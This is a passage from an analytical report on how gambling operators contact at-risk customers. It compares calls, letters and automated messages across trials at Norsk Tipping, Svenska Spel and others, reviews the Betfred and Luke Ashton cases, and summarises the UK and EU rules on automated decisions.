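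A control group chosen in the same way and at the same time, but not contacted, solves the problem because its members also regress to the mean. The useful result from Norsk Tipping is therefore the 23-point gap with the control group, not the 30 percent fall.

### Norsk Tipping's later care calls

Jonsson and colleagues studied Norsk Tipping again in a 2026 paper, which Landauer summarised for the research review *The WAGER*. The company contacted 4,752 customers between 2022 and 2024, and 57 percent of them completed a care call. Some had high losses, some had a high-risk rating from the company's tracking system, and others had contacted the company themselves. The researchers compared each person's gambling in the 12 weeks before and after the call and found small to medium reductions on all six measures, with the largest in days of gambling and net losses.

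Nearly 44 percent lowered their loss limit during the call, which partly supports Norsk Tipping's claim that a high proportion of calls end with the player taking action. If that share refers only to completed calls, as it probably does, about a quarter of all the customers the company tried to reach lowered their limit. Customers who lowered their limit cut their gambling more than those who did not. The lower limit may have caused this, but people who agree to one probably already wanted to gamble less.

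The study had no comparison group that went without a call, so it cannot show how much of the reduction the calls caused. The differences between groups of customers are an especially strong reason for caution. The largest reductions came from customers who had sought contact through the company's Spillepuls programme, new customers with high losses, and customers who had recently moved into the high-risk category. Customers with a long-standing high-risk rating and those over 30 with high losses changed least.

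Customers who have just become high-risk may show a larger fall because contact works better early, before habits have set. But regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern, because these customers are likely to be at a temporary peak, while long-term high-risk customers are behaving as usual. These results don't justify an operator ending calls to the long-term group, whose smaller fall may include just as much real change.

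### Calls, then messages, then a limit

*Real world trial* (Sarkar, 2026), a study by the gambling software company Playtech, covers 7,809 players over two years. Teams at three gambling brands tried for 12 days to speak by phone with players at high risk. If they could not get through, the player received up to three messages while the calls continued. Players who still could not be reached had a monthly loss limit imposed on their accounts.

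Sarkar, who works for Playtech, compared the five days before and after each round of contact. Players gambled on 21 percent fewer days, and their losses per gambling day fell by 45 percent. Over 15 days, these reductions shrank to 17 and 36 percent. Fourteen percent of the players did not gamble in the first five days, but only 5 percent had still not gambled by day 15.

Sarkar mentions no control group, and five days is a short period. A player who has just lost heavily may stop because he has run out of money, then start again when his wages arrive. His gambling would then fall sharply and gradually return even if no one had contacted him. The contacts may also have had a real effect that wore off within weeks. Comparing the same players before and after contact cannot distinguish between these explanations.

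The combined figures also don't show which step reduced gambling. Players choose whether to cut back after a conversation, but a loss limit forces them to stop at that operator. An average across both could show a large reduction even if the calls and messages had no effect. Sarkar's conference presentation was due to break down the results by type of contact, which would be more useful to an operator than the overall figure.

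The order of the steps is still worth copying. Staff first try to talk to the customer, people who don't answer get messages, and the case stays open if they still don't respond. Under Svenska Spel's procedure, a customer who ignored three calls became part of the comparison group.

### Automatic invitations to take a self-test

Trials of fully automatic contact have had much less encouraging results. Most concern invitations to a self-test, a short questionnaire that gives customers feedback on their gambling. *Inviting Online Gamblers To Do A Self-test* (Jonsson, Lakew and Lindner, 2025) randomly divided 12,000 Svenska Spel customers into three groups. Two groups saw an on-screen invitation after logging in, one to a 15-question test and the other to a five-question test. The third group saw no invitation.

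About 6 percent of those invited started a test, and nearly all of them finished it. Over the next four weeks, the researchers found no difference between the groups in theoretical loss, net spending, days of play or time spent gambling. Slightly more of the invited customers visited the company's page on gambling habits (13 to 14 percent, compared with 11 percent of those not invited), but they did not make more use of limits or self-exclusion.

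The low uptake explains much of this. Of the 8,000 people invited, 444 completed a test, and only 2 percent of those, about nine people, had results that indicated a gambling problem. Even if the feedback had persuaded all nine to stop gambling, the average for the whole group would hardly have changed. The researchers accept that the trial may have been too small to detect an effect, because they had expected more tests and more results that showed a problem.

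The invitations also got the weakest response from the people who most needed them. Only 2.8 percent of customers aged 18 to 25 completed a test, compared with 7.8 percent of those aged 76 or over, although gambling problems are much more common among the young. Heavy gamblers completed fewer tests than recreational gamblers. The heavy gamblers who took part reported no more trouble than the recreational ones, and the researchers suspect that people understated their problems.

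A direct message can attract more people to a self-test. The same researchers looked at ATG, a Swedish betting company that sent a link to the test to almost 150,000 customers. About 16 percent started the test and 10 percent finished it. Few ATG customers did anything after taking a self-test, whether they had found it through the message or another way. Only 1 percent lowered a limit, and 1.8 percent raised one.

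Making the test compulsory raises uptake, but many customers who take it do not take it seriously. In the trial with new casino customers, 38.9 percent of those who faced a mandatory test completed it, against 4.8 percent of those who received up to four voluntary invitations. Most of the others in the mandatory group got around the test, which they could do with the browser's back button. Among those who took it, about a third spent less than three seconds per question, and 46 percent answered zero to everything. An operator that relied on these answers to rule out risk would wrongly clear some customers in trouble.

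The mandatory test had no effect on gambling, but it also did not drive customers away. In the following four weeks, 87.1 percent of those given the test gambled at least once, compared with 85.2 percent of those who received nothing. This trial does not support operators' occasional worry that intrusive messages will send customers to a competitor.

### Feedback on a customer's own spending

An automatic message can also tell the customer what he has spent. Auer and Griffiths cite their earlier research with 1,015 online gamblers, in which people who received feedback about the time and money they had spent gambled less afterwards. They found the same in a later study of Swedish gamblers, and two more of their studies suggest that showing people how their spending compares with other people's helps too. Auer works for Neccton, which supplies the risk score that Fanatics uses, so independent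 replication would be valuable.

General prompts to use a tool seem to achieve little. In a Swedish study that Auer and Griffiths describe, the operator prompted some customers to set a deposit limit of any size, and they later lost as much as customers who saw no prompt.

In a review of 11 studies, personalised feedback worked best for people with more severe gambling problems, when it came with information about gambling, and when it formed part of a motivational conversation. It worked less well when researchers told people their score on a measure of gambling severity. This is another reason to prefer a message about six deposits since midnight to one about a suspected gambling problem.

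The difference between the Norsk Tipping letter and the Swedish self-test invitations is consistent with this. Both were one-way contacts, but the letter contained the customer's own figures, and 96 percent of the letters arrived. The invitation asked customers to answer questions before learning anything, and about 94 percent of people closed or ignored it. The letter also went to customers with extreme losses, whereas half of the people in the invitation trial were recreational gamblers, so the difference in content may be only part of the explanation. Even so, operators should put the useful information in the automatic message itself rather than behind a link.

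### Sender, channel and reply

The studies change several things about a contact at once: whether an employee or a system sends it, the channel (such as telephone, post or a message on the screen), and whether the customer can reply and get an answer. They therefore do not show that contact works only when it comes from a person.

| Contact | Sender | Channel | Can the customer get an answer? | Result against a comparison group |
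|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Tipping call | Employee | Telephone | Yes | 23 points better over 12 months |
| Norsk Tipping letter | Company, with prepared wording | Post | Not from the letter | 6 points better over 12 months |
| Svenska Spel call | Employee | Telephone | Yes | About 6 points better over 4 weeks, not randomised |
| Norsk Tipping care calls, 2022 to 2024 | Employee | Telephone | Yes | No comparison group |
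| Playtech sequence | Employee first, then prepared messages | Telephone and messages | During calls | No comparison group mentioned |
| Voluntary self-test | System | Screen | Only feedback from the test | No effect found |
| Mandatory self-test | System | Screen | Only feedback from the test | No effect found |

In every study with a call, an employee telephoned the customer, who could reply. The advantage of calls over letters at Norsk Tipping could come from the employee's involvement, the use of the telephone, the chance to reply, or the help employees gave with setting limits during the call. The content also differed, despite the effort to match it. Jonsson told Science Norway that the letters were closer to pure feedback and lacked the motivational elements of a call. For instance, an employee could work out with a customer how much money a new limit would save him.

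Auer and Griffiths' Dutch study covers 1,876 customers of Nederlandse Loterij who received an e-mail and 700 who received a call, and it excludes anyone the company contacted more than once. The researchers compared these customers with uncontacted customers of the same gender and similar age who had staked and deposited similar amounts in the previous 30 days. This is a sensible way to reduce the problem of regression to the mean without a randomised trial, but the researchers found no match for 38 percent of the contacted customers and had to leave them out. The company also did not choose at random whom to e-mail and whom to call, so a difference between the two groups could reflect the customers rather than the channel.

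None of these studies compared sending the same message through the same channel automatically and after an employee had approved it, which is the comparison an operator needs when choosing between the two. Customers could not tell which they had received unless the company told them, so any difference in results would have to come from speed or from the employee's decisions about whom to leave out and what to change. The Norsk Tipping letter suggests what a good prepared message can achieve, and a system could send such a letter as easily as a person could.

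The studies also didn't compare calls with written conversations with an employee, or with conversations with an AI system. Comparing calls with written conversations would show whether the human voice matters or only the chance to reply. Future studies could also test whether a prepared message works better when customers can set a limit with one tap, which would give them some of the practical help that the callers offered.

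These results also provide little evidence on whether a man making his sixth deposit at 3 a.m. would stop if he got a message during the losing session, or whether a call the next morning would do more. Norsk Tipping's staff talked to customers about a year of losses, so it made little difference whether they rang on Monday or Thursday. The self-test invitations appeared at login, before the customer had begun to play, and the Playtech process ran for 12 days.

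Another limitation of all the studies is that the researchers could see gambling only at the company concerned. Lower spending there is good evidence of less harm only if the customer has not moved their gambling to another company. Norsk Tipping has almost 80 percent of the regulated market in Norway, so customers there have fewer other places to gamble. In Sweden, where many licensed companies compete, a customer who cuts back at Svenska Spel can open an account elsewhere within minutes. Hakansson and colleagues add that a call might push an offended customer towards another operator.

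### The next randomised trial

Jonsson and colleagues call for an independent replication of the Norsk Tipping trial. Norsk Tipping had no say in the trial's design, but Jonsson works for Sustainable Interaction, a company that sells responsible gambling services to operators, and he has led most of the studies described here. Most of the customers in these studies also came from state-owned companies, and a commercial operator might run its calls differently.

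The University of Bergen is testing motivational phone calls to customers of Norsk Rikstoto, which runs betting on horse races in Norway. According to FindATrial's *Proactive phone calls to Norsk Rikstoto customers to reduce risky gambling*, participants are aged 18 to 50 and have never received such a call. The operator's algorithm must have flagged them as high-risk on at least five of the last 30 days. Each week, the researchers randomly assign nine of 15 such customers to a call and six to no call. They will compare the two groups' theoretical loss over the first 90 days and from day 91 to day 180.

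The Bergen trial is especially relevant because it uses a risk model to flag customers. Norsk Tipping's trial selected people by their losses over a year, so it does not show what happens when staff call customers whom a model has flagged. Some flags will be wrong, and a call to someone who has no problem can do little good. The Bergen result will include these cases, as any operator's results would.

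The trial has no group that receives a letter or an automatic message, so it can show only whether a call is better than no contact. It is also small. Tundra Space's *Effects of Proactive Call to Customers of Norsk Rikstoto* lists a planned total of 195 participants, which means about 117 would be called and 78 would not, and a completion date of 31 December 2026. By the usual formula, a trial of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely customers vary. The difference between calls and no contact at Norsk Tipping was about 0.33, and that included only the called customers who answered the telephone. If calls work just as well at Norsk Rikstoto, the trial could still easily miss the effect.

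## The cost of silence, delay and unwarranted contact

Every arrangement has drawbacks for some customers, because a calling team can reach only some of those flagged and automatic messages may change nothing. In the earlier example, the system flagged 6,830 of 100,000 customers, of whom 1,980 were in trouble. Suppose staff try to call 500 flagged customers a week, in no particular order. About 145 of the first 500 will be in trouble. If 63 percent answer, as at Norsk Tipping, staff will talk to about 91 of these 145 and miss the other 54. They will also talk to about 220 people who didn't need a call. After that week, another 1,835 flagged people in trouble will still be waiting for a call, and the 1,020 whom the system missed won't be on the list.

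If the system instead writes to all 6,830 at once, nobody has to wait. But 4,850 people get a message they do not need, and an unknown number of the 1,980 in trouble read it and carry on gambling.

| Customer | Staff-led contact | Staff-approved contact | Automatic contact | Automated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble, but not flagged | Keeps losing unless an employee notices something | The same | Keeps losing, and perhaps no employee ever looks at the account | May get help if he writes first |
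| Flagged and waiting | May wait weeks for a free caller | Waits until someone approves the message | Hardly waits | Hardly waits |
| Not reached | Hears nothing unless staff try again or write | May never open the message | May never open the message | May never reply |
| Reached, but nothing changes | Caller hears the refusal and can try something else | Carries on, perhaps unnoticed | Carries on, while the company's records show a contact | Carries on, perhaps after a poor answer |
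| Contacted without need | Takes an awkward call and uses up a caller's time | Is spared if the approver spots the mistake | Closes a message, as thousands of others do | Closes it, or discusses a problem he does not have |

### Harm that continued because nobody acted

After the bookmaker Betfred flagged an account for a safer gambling review, it would not flag that account again for seven days, according to Racing Post's *Betfred pay £900,000 to settle Gambling Commission investigation*. This rule contributed to delays in contacting customers. One customer lost £17,900 within 24 hours without any additional interaction. The Gambling Commission also found that the site made too few automated interactions, so the company did not identify and contact customers promptly enough. Betfred's online business agreed to pay £900,000 and changed its procedures.

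Without a pause between flags, the same few customers could fill the review list every day. But the pause should apply only to repeat reviews of the same behaviour. The system can keep scoring the customer and end the pause early if their losses rise well above the level that led to the first flag.

The Commission's criticism supports faster automatic contact, but the Betfred case doesn't show that a message would have stopped the customer. The bingo customer who triggered 56 pop-ups kept playing. A temporary restriction would have stopped the Betfred customer's losses there, however he responded to a message.

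A delay costs the customer only the losses that an earlier contact would have prevented. A customer with a theoretical loss of £100 a week who waits 14 weeks for a call can expect to lose £1,400 in that time. If an immediate call had the same 26-point advantage as calls had over the first 12 weeks at Norsk Tipping, it would have saved him about £360. Nobody has measured what a message in the middle of a heavy session saves. If it saved only 5 percent of £17,900, that would be almost £900 in one day. An operator should therefore worry more about a delay of a few hours for someone losing heavily now than about a delay of several weeks for someone losing steadily.

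### The death of Luke Ashton

Luke Ashton, a 40-year-old from Leicester, took his own life in April 2021 after gambling with Betfair. An inquest in 2023 examined what the company had done to protect him, and the coroner then sent a formal warning to Betfair's parent company, the Gambling Commission and the government. Cartwright (2023) wrote in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths* that Betfair used an algorithm to help its staff monitor customers' gambling. The algorithm did not flag Ashton, although his time online, deposits and losses had all increased. Betfair rated him low-risk in the months before his death, and he gambled most intensely in the last ten weeks.

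From July 2019 until Ashton's death, Betfair's only measure was to send him e-mails about its protection tools. He already knew about such tools because he had set limits on his account and excluded himself from some products. Cartwright found that the tools did not amount to meaningful interaction with a gambler whose problem was getting worse. He was also concerned that the company seemed to judge its responsibilities only by regulatory standards, not by current good practice.

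One reason Cartwright gave for the missed flag was that Betfair did not consider Ashton's gambling exceptional compared with its average customer. Comparing it with his own past gambling would have been more useful. He lost about £5,500 over roughly 1,000 bets in the month before he died, according to The Independent's *Betfair ‘failed to adequately protect’ gambler who took own life* (2026). The Irish Times' *Flutter’s Betfair unit targeted gambling addict, London court hears in landmark case* (2026) reports a net outlay with the company of £22,243 between 2012 and 2021. If the two figures are comparable, he lost about a quarter of his nine-year total in that month.

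Betfair's barrister later told the High Court that Ashton showed "signs of control", such as largely avoiding late-night betting. A model that weights night play heavily would have lowered his risk score for the same reason. But according to Leigh Day, the law firm that represents the family, an expert at the inquest said that Betfair should have recognised the risk and then called Ashton, restricted his gambling or closed his account.

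Cartwright concluded that a gambling disorder contributed to Ashton's decision to take his own life. But the High Court dismissed the family's negligence claim in November 2026. Barrister Magazine's *High Court narrows gambling-operator duty* reports that Mr Justice Swift found the family had not established that Ashton had the necessary form of gambling disorder, or that Betfair knew or should have known of such a risk. Betfair had also argued that Ashton might have gambled just as much elsewhere, as he had registered with several other bookmakers.

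It is therefore uncertain whether a call would have saved him, and Cartwright wrote only that the missed opportunities "may possibly have changed the outcome". The inquest provides stronger evidence of how such a system can fail. An operator that contacts only flagged customers will contact nobody in a case like this, whether a person or a machine makes the contact. An e-mail that lists protection tools offers little to a customer who already uses them and is still in trouble.

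Such e-mails can also make a company's protection look better in its records than it is. In *Context matters*, Selin and Kauppila (2026) combined the findings of 37 qualitative studies and concluded that measures aimed at individuals shift responsibility onto gamblers and staff. An e-mail about limits does this in a small way, because it leaves the next step to the customer while the company records a contact.

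### Calling some customers or writing to all

With 500 attempted calls a week, staff need about 14 weeks to work through 6,830 flags. If a new list replaced the old one every month, they could try to call only about 32 percent of the customers on it. The operator has to choose between calling a few people and writing to everyone, and the trial at Norsk Tipping allows a rough comparison of the two. The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast.

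By the earlier estimate, a call cuts theoretical loss by 23 points when it reaches someone, and a letter does so by 6 points. Calls reach 63 percent of people and letters reach 96 percent, so the average cut is 14.5 points per attempted call and 5.8 points per letter sent, assuming that contact does nothing for people it doesn't reach.

Calling alone has the same effect as sending everyone a letter when staff can try to call about 40 percent of the flagged customers (5.8 ÷ 14.5). The last column of the table assumes that everyone gets a letter and that a completed call's effect replaces the letter's.

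| Share of customers staff try to call | Weeks of calling | Calls alone | Letters alone | Letters to all, plus calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.4 points | 5.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 20% | 2.7 | 2.9 points | 5.8 points | 7.9 points |
| 40% | 5.5 | 5.8 points | 5.8 points | 10.1 points |
| 100% | 13.7 | 14.5 points | 5.8 points | 16.6 points |

Using both a letter and a call is the best option in every row. The letter worked best in the first 12 weeks, so it would help customers while they wait for a call. Jonsson and colleagues did not test a letter followed by a call, but the combination beats letters alone as long as a completed call after a letter does more than the letter would have done alone.

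The comparison between calls alone and letters alone is less reliable because it assumes that all flagged customers lose the same amount. A sensible team would first call those who lose most. If the top 20 percent of the list accounted for 60 percent of expected losses, calling only them would cut the total by 8.7 percent, more than sending letters to everyone would. The 40 percent threshold is therefore better read as a share of losses than of customers.

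Letters would compare better if fewer people answered calls. If staff reached 40 percent of the people they tried, as in the Swedish study, they would have to try calling about 63 percent of the list to match the letters. If a completed call were worth only 6 points, roughly the difference in that study, even trying to call everyone would not match the letters.

The type of message matters even more. The trial tested a posted letter containing the customer's own figures, and an operator cannot assume that an on-screen prompt will have the same 6-point effect. The Swedish invitations to take a self-test had no measurable effect on gambling. If a prompt has no effect, sending it to everyone adds nothing, and calls are more effective however few staff can make.

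No model had flagged the customers in the trial, whereas in the example 71 percent of the flagged customers are not in trouble. If calls and letters have no effect on those customers, all the results shrink to less than a third of their size. The 40 percent threshold stays the same because the effects of calls and letters shrink by the same proportion.

An operator can also try to make more calls. Of 500 attempts a week, about 315 would lead to a conversation. At Norsk Tipping's average of six minutes, that is about 32 hours of talking, less than one full-time job. Yet 500 customers a week is almost five times the pace of the Swedish team of two to three employees. Much of the work is probably reading accounts, dialling, trying again and writing notes. If software took over some of this, without contacting customers itself, the same staff could call more people.

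### What an unneeded contact costs

The trials of calls and letters measured gambling, so they provide little evidence on shame or irritation. But a customer who can afford his losses may feel accused when a stranger rings about them, and a customer in trouble may feel exposed. Someone else in the household may also open a letter and learn about gambling that the customer had kept secret. An e-mail or a message inside the account carries less of this risk.

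Some evidence of irritation comes from affordability checks, which examine a customer's finances and are more intrusive than a message about deposits. Barber reports in *The Gambling Commission has form when it comes to burying inconvenient evidence* that more than 77 percent of 12,000 respondents to a Commission survey in 2021 disagreed with the idea of these checks. People who felt strongly were probably more likely to respond. The result shows that many customers object to scrutiny, but not how many would mind a short message.

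Customers may also learn to close safer gambling messages without reading them, especially if most do not apply to them. Unneeded messages could then make a later, needed one less effective. Limiting how often the system may write would reduce this risk, but as the Betfred case shows, the limit must not hide new signs of harm.

The industry often warns that customers will move to unlicensed sites. Barber quotes a lawyer's warning about this risk from financial checks, but gives no figures. The studies Selin and Kauppila reviewed describe people moving to other gambling products after some measures, although few of the studies focused on online gambling. The risk is probably greater with a restriction than with a message, since a customer can close a message and stay. Even Sweden's mandatory self-test did not drive customers away.

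### When messages prompt gambling

A message from a gambling company can also make people gamble more. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with Australians who regularly bet on sports or races and had said they were willing to opt out of direct marketing, such as e-mails, texts and app notifications. The researchers asked one group to opt out with every betting company where they had an account and to send proof, while the other group continued to receive marketing. Both groups reported their betting every 48 hours for two weeks in August 2023.

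| Average per person | Marketing continued (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | 23% fewer |
| Money bet over two weeks | A$185.50 | A$113.40 | 39% less |
| Short-term harms per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | 67% fewer |

The harms came from a list of ten that included feeling distressed about one's betting. About half the participants scored in the moderate-risk or problem range of the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), so the sample included many people an operator would want to protect.

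The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 151 people from the opt-out group for not sending the required proof, leaving only 96. The other group had no similar task. People who send proof may be more determined to cut down or have fewer accounts to deal with, either of which could mean less betting even without the opt-out. The two groups were broadly similar at the start, although 70 percent of those who kept receiving marketing bet on races at least weekly, compared with 59 percent of those who opted out. The researchers, who call the study exploratory, also relied on participants' own reports and did not register their analysis in advance.

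Other research has similar findings but is mostly observational. McGrane, Pryce and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies in *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* One study followed Australian bettors for a week and linked direct messages to higher spending on bets, with the strongest link for text messages. In seven studies, people at higher risk seemed to report that advertising influenced their gambling more.

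Neither work tested safer gambling messages, and McGrane and colleagues excluded such studies. A notice about losses is very different from a free bet, but it arrives on the same phone, under the same logo, and may open the same app. A customer who has not gambled for three days could read it, log in to check his account and place a bet. An operator can reduce this risk by showing the message while the customer is already playing, or by sending one that he can read and act on without entering the betting pages.

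The experiment also supports stopping marketing to flagged customers, which requires no contact. The system can do this at once for all 6,830, without accusing anyone or adding calls for staff. This removes a possible trigger for the 1,980 people in trouble, and the other 4,850 miss only some offers.

### Is silence the cautious choice?

When a company is unsure about a flag, silence can look like the careful option, because a hurtful or mistaken message is harm the company has caused, while losses it failed to prevent look like the customer's own doing. English courts have given some support to this distinction. In the Ashton case, the judge rejected a general duty to intervene whenever customers show signs of problem gambling. He left room for claims only in narrow circumstances, such as when the company is on notice that a customer has a recognised gambling disorder, or when the customer's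 behaviour is so extreme that it shows a total lack of control.

The main weakness of this argument is that a gambling company isn't a bystander. It accepts every deposit, earns money from the losses and often sends offers. Ashton's family argued that Betfair had helped create the risk by giving him free bets and other inducements. They lost in court, but the point still matters when a company decides how to behave. A company that says nothing to the man about his sixth deposit at 3 a.m., then sends him a bonus offer at breakfast, has contacted him about gambling but not about his safety.

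A court also decides the narrower question of when a company must pay damages. In *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026), Bethan Lloyd, a partner at the law firm Wiggin, says the judgment matters mainly because it narrows when an operator can be held to have known about a customer's disorder. The ruling could even give companies a reason not to call customers, because a customer who mentions a diagnosis during a care call may put the company on notice.

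Deliberate ignorance is risky, because the courts consider what a company ought to have known as well as what it knew. Bird & Bird's *Gibson v Betfair gambling operators duties clarified* describes a case that Betfair won because the customer had concealed his disorder and the company had made appropriate checks. The regulator can also act against a company for slow contact, as it did against Betfred, even when no customer has won a claim for damages.

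Silence can still be the better choice for some flags. Let *p* be the precision of the flag, *B* the average benefit of a contact to a customer in trouble, and *C* its average cost to a customer who is not. Contact does more good than harm when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At the 29 percent precision in the main example, *B* has to be at least about 2.5 times *C*. At the low threshold, where precision was 9 percent, it has to be about ten times *C*. At the online casino, where 72 percent of flags were correct, *B* can be less than half of *C*. If an untroubled customer can close a message in two seconds, *C* is very small, so even a small *B* can justify sending it. But if the message does nothing for customers in trouble, *B* is zero and no level of precision justifies sending it, even if it does no harm.

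### Is unasked contact paternalistic?

Critics of early contact object that adults may spend their money as they like. A company that contacts a customer unasked has studied his habits and decided that he may be unable to manage them. In the Ashton case, Betfair's barrister argued that accepting the family's claim would undermine personal autonomy, and the judge gave that principle weight. The objection is strongest when the customer knows what he has lost and can afford it, which may be true of many of the 4,850 people wrongly flagged.

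For many others, contact can support autonomy. The people who lose the most are often the worst at estimating their losses, and someone who thinks he has lost £2,000 when he has lost £9,000 can't properly decide whether gambling is worth the money. A message with the correct figure leaves the decision to him. Ashton had tried to restrain his gambling with limits and exclusions, and a call to ask whether they were working would have helped him carry out that decision.

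Critics can fairly object that the company has power over the account, so a customer may agree to a limit because he fears losing access, and a third or fourth call begins to feel like pressure. Staff can reduce this problem by telling him at the start whether his account is at risk and by accepting a clear refusal unless new and serious signs appear. A restriction needs a much stronger justification than a call, because it overrides his choice for as long as it lasts.

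A company also cannot tell how freely a customer chooses. Mondaq's *Consent Is Objective, Not Subjective* describes a dispute over marketing that Sky Betting and Gaming sent to a man with a gambling addiction. In January 2025 the High Court held that his consent was invalid because the addiction had compromised his autonomy. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in 2026. It held that consent depends on what a person does, such as ticking a box, and not on his state of mind, because otherwise no company could be sure it had consent.

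The same uncertainty is a reason to offer help before imposing a restriction, since the company cannot tell from a flag whether a customer who keeps playing has lost control. But it does not justify saying nothing. If a company accepts a ticked box as permission to send a customer free bets, it can hardly claim that telling him how much he has lost would be too intrusive.

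## What the rules require, permit and forbid

A negligence claim like the Ashton family's reaches court only after the harm has happened. Licence conditions and data protection law apply earlier, when a company decides what its system may do by itself. In Great Britain, online gambling operators must automate part of their response to harm but must also let customers challenge what the system does to them.

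### Automated action in Great Britain

Provision 3.4.3 of the Gambling Commission's licence code sets online operators 14 requirements on customer interaction. Requirement 11 obliges them to use automated processes to act in good time on "strong indicators of harm". Under requirement 7, their systems must also alert staff to signs of risk. An operator therefore can't rely on staff alone or software alone. If it breaches the provision, it risks a financial penalty, the loss of its licence or prosecution.

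The Gambling Commission gives examples of automated action for a significant level of harm: an immediate block on gambling, a block on deposits, or a deposit limit. An automatic message alone would probably not be enough. The Commission's guidance ranks operators' actions by strength. The weakest are pop-ups, e-mails and information about spending, followed by telephone calls and then requiring the customer to set a spending limit. The strong actions are imposing a limit or a time-out and stopping direct marketing, and the last resort is ending the relationship with the customer.

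Operators must also offer the same protection overnight and at weekends as during the day, so they can't rely solely on a team that starts at 8 a.m. to protect a man who is losing heavily at 3 a.m. The Commission says that if staff can't reach a customer, it may be appropriate to suspend or restrict the account until they do, depending on how worried they are.

The Commission does not define a strong indicator of harm. CMS's *Gambling Commission Customer Interaction Guidance* (2023), a law firm's summary, explains that one sign may be strong by itself, a behaviour may be strong because it is unusually pronounced, or several weaker signs may together amount to a strong one. Each operator sets the threshold in its own procedures. Wiggin's *Remote Customer Interaction Guidance* (2023) objected that treatment would therefore vary between operators, although the Commission wanted consistency.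 Six deposits in a night could trigger an automatic block at one operator and only an e-mail at another. An operator could also set its threshold so high that its system rarely has to act.

Under Requirement 10, an operator that has identified strong indicators must stop marketing to the customer and prevent them from taking up new bonus offers. The Commission expects operators to automate this in some cases, and to apply it across all their products and, where relevant, the companies in their group.

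Under Requirement 14, the share of customers an operator interacts with each year should at least match the rate of problem gambling for the products it offers. Some respondents to the Gambling Commission's consultation on the guidance warned that operators might meet this minimum with very light contacts or by counting the same customer several times. The Commission kept the requirement but distinguished generic safer gambling messages from customer interaction. A banner that every customer sees should therefore not count, but a pop-up that responds to one customer's deposits can, so an operator could still reach the minimum largely with automatic messages.

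### Manual review in each case, or only on request

Under the second part of Requirement 11, an operator that uses automated processes "must manually review their operation in each individual customer's case" and let the customer contest any automated decision that affects him. Read literally, this requires a person to look at every case, whether or not the customer complains.

The Commission's guidance is less strict. If a fully automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a customer, the operator has to tell them about the decision and their right to contest it. Staff have to carry out a "substantive (manual) review" only if the customer contests the decision.

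The Commission first proposed a stricter reading, but operators objected to the cost and argued that it went beyond data protection law. In 2023 the Commission adopted the lighter reading without changing the wording of the requirement. Industry lawyers welcomed the result, which Wiggin called "far more palatable". Whyte (2023), in *Revised remote customer interaction guidance comes into effect*, told operators that manual review is necessary only when a customer contests the decision.

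The licence code is binding, however, while operators only have to take the guidance into account. One way to reconcile the two would be for staff to do a quick check that the process worked in every case, and a full reconsideration of the decision on request. The guidance doesn't clearly distinguish between these, because it treats "manual" and "substantive" review as the same thing.

Under the guidance, an immediate block may stay in force until a member of staff has considered the case and the operator has taken final action. Staff therefore have to review the account whether or not the customer complains. A customer blocked at 3 a.m. should not have to complain before an employee opens his case at 8 a.m. Neither the requirement nor its guidance sets a deadline for the review, so operators need to set their own.

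Whyte also advised operators to document how they apply the guidance, especially where they depart from it, because the Commission has interpreted its guidance very literally in the past. A record of who checked each restriction, and when, would help an operator under either reading.

### Solely automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain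 suitable safeguards.

According to an analysis on Mondaq, Article 22 matters to gambling companies mainly when a system blocks or closes an account or refuses a withdrawal. The analysis recommends that trained staff review these decisions and overrule them where appropriate. Before blocking customers automatically in an EU country, a company should check whether that country's gambling law authorises it.

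A company can't always escape Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a lender refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have been poorly protected, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender could not have explained the score.

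Gambling operators often buy risk scores from suppliers such as Mindway AI and Neccton. If an operator's staff close almost every account scored above 80, the supplier's score could count as the decision, even though an employee closes each account. If staff use the score only to choose whose records to read first, and often decide to do nothing, the comparison with SCHUFA is much weaker.

### The UK since February 2026

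Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026).

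In the UK, a company may therefore now make most significant decisions automatically, as long as it has the required safeguards. It must give customers information about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Companies in the EU still need one of the three exceptions, so an international operator that uses the same automatic block everywhere could break EU data protection law even if it complies with the UK's.

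The ICO has published draft guidance on the new articles. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the older guidance will remain available until the final version is ready, and a statutory code of practice will follow. The draft is the best indication of how the ICO reads the law, but its details may change.

### Messages, limits and blocks

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out three conditions for the safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM) to apply. The system must make a decision about a person, the decision must be significant, and there must have been no meaningful human involvement in it.

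A system that only applies a simple rule that a person has set may not be making a decision. The ICO's example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. By the same reasoning, a cap of £1,000 a day on every customer's deposits is the company's decision, and the system enforces it. Blocking everyone whom a model rates as high-risk is different, because the model evaluates each customer's personal data. A rule that blocks anyone who loses £2,000 and deposits six times in a night falls between the two. A British operator would gain little by arguing that such a rule is not a decision, since Requirement 11 lets customers contest automated decisions anyway.

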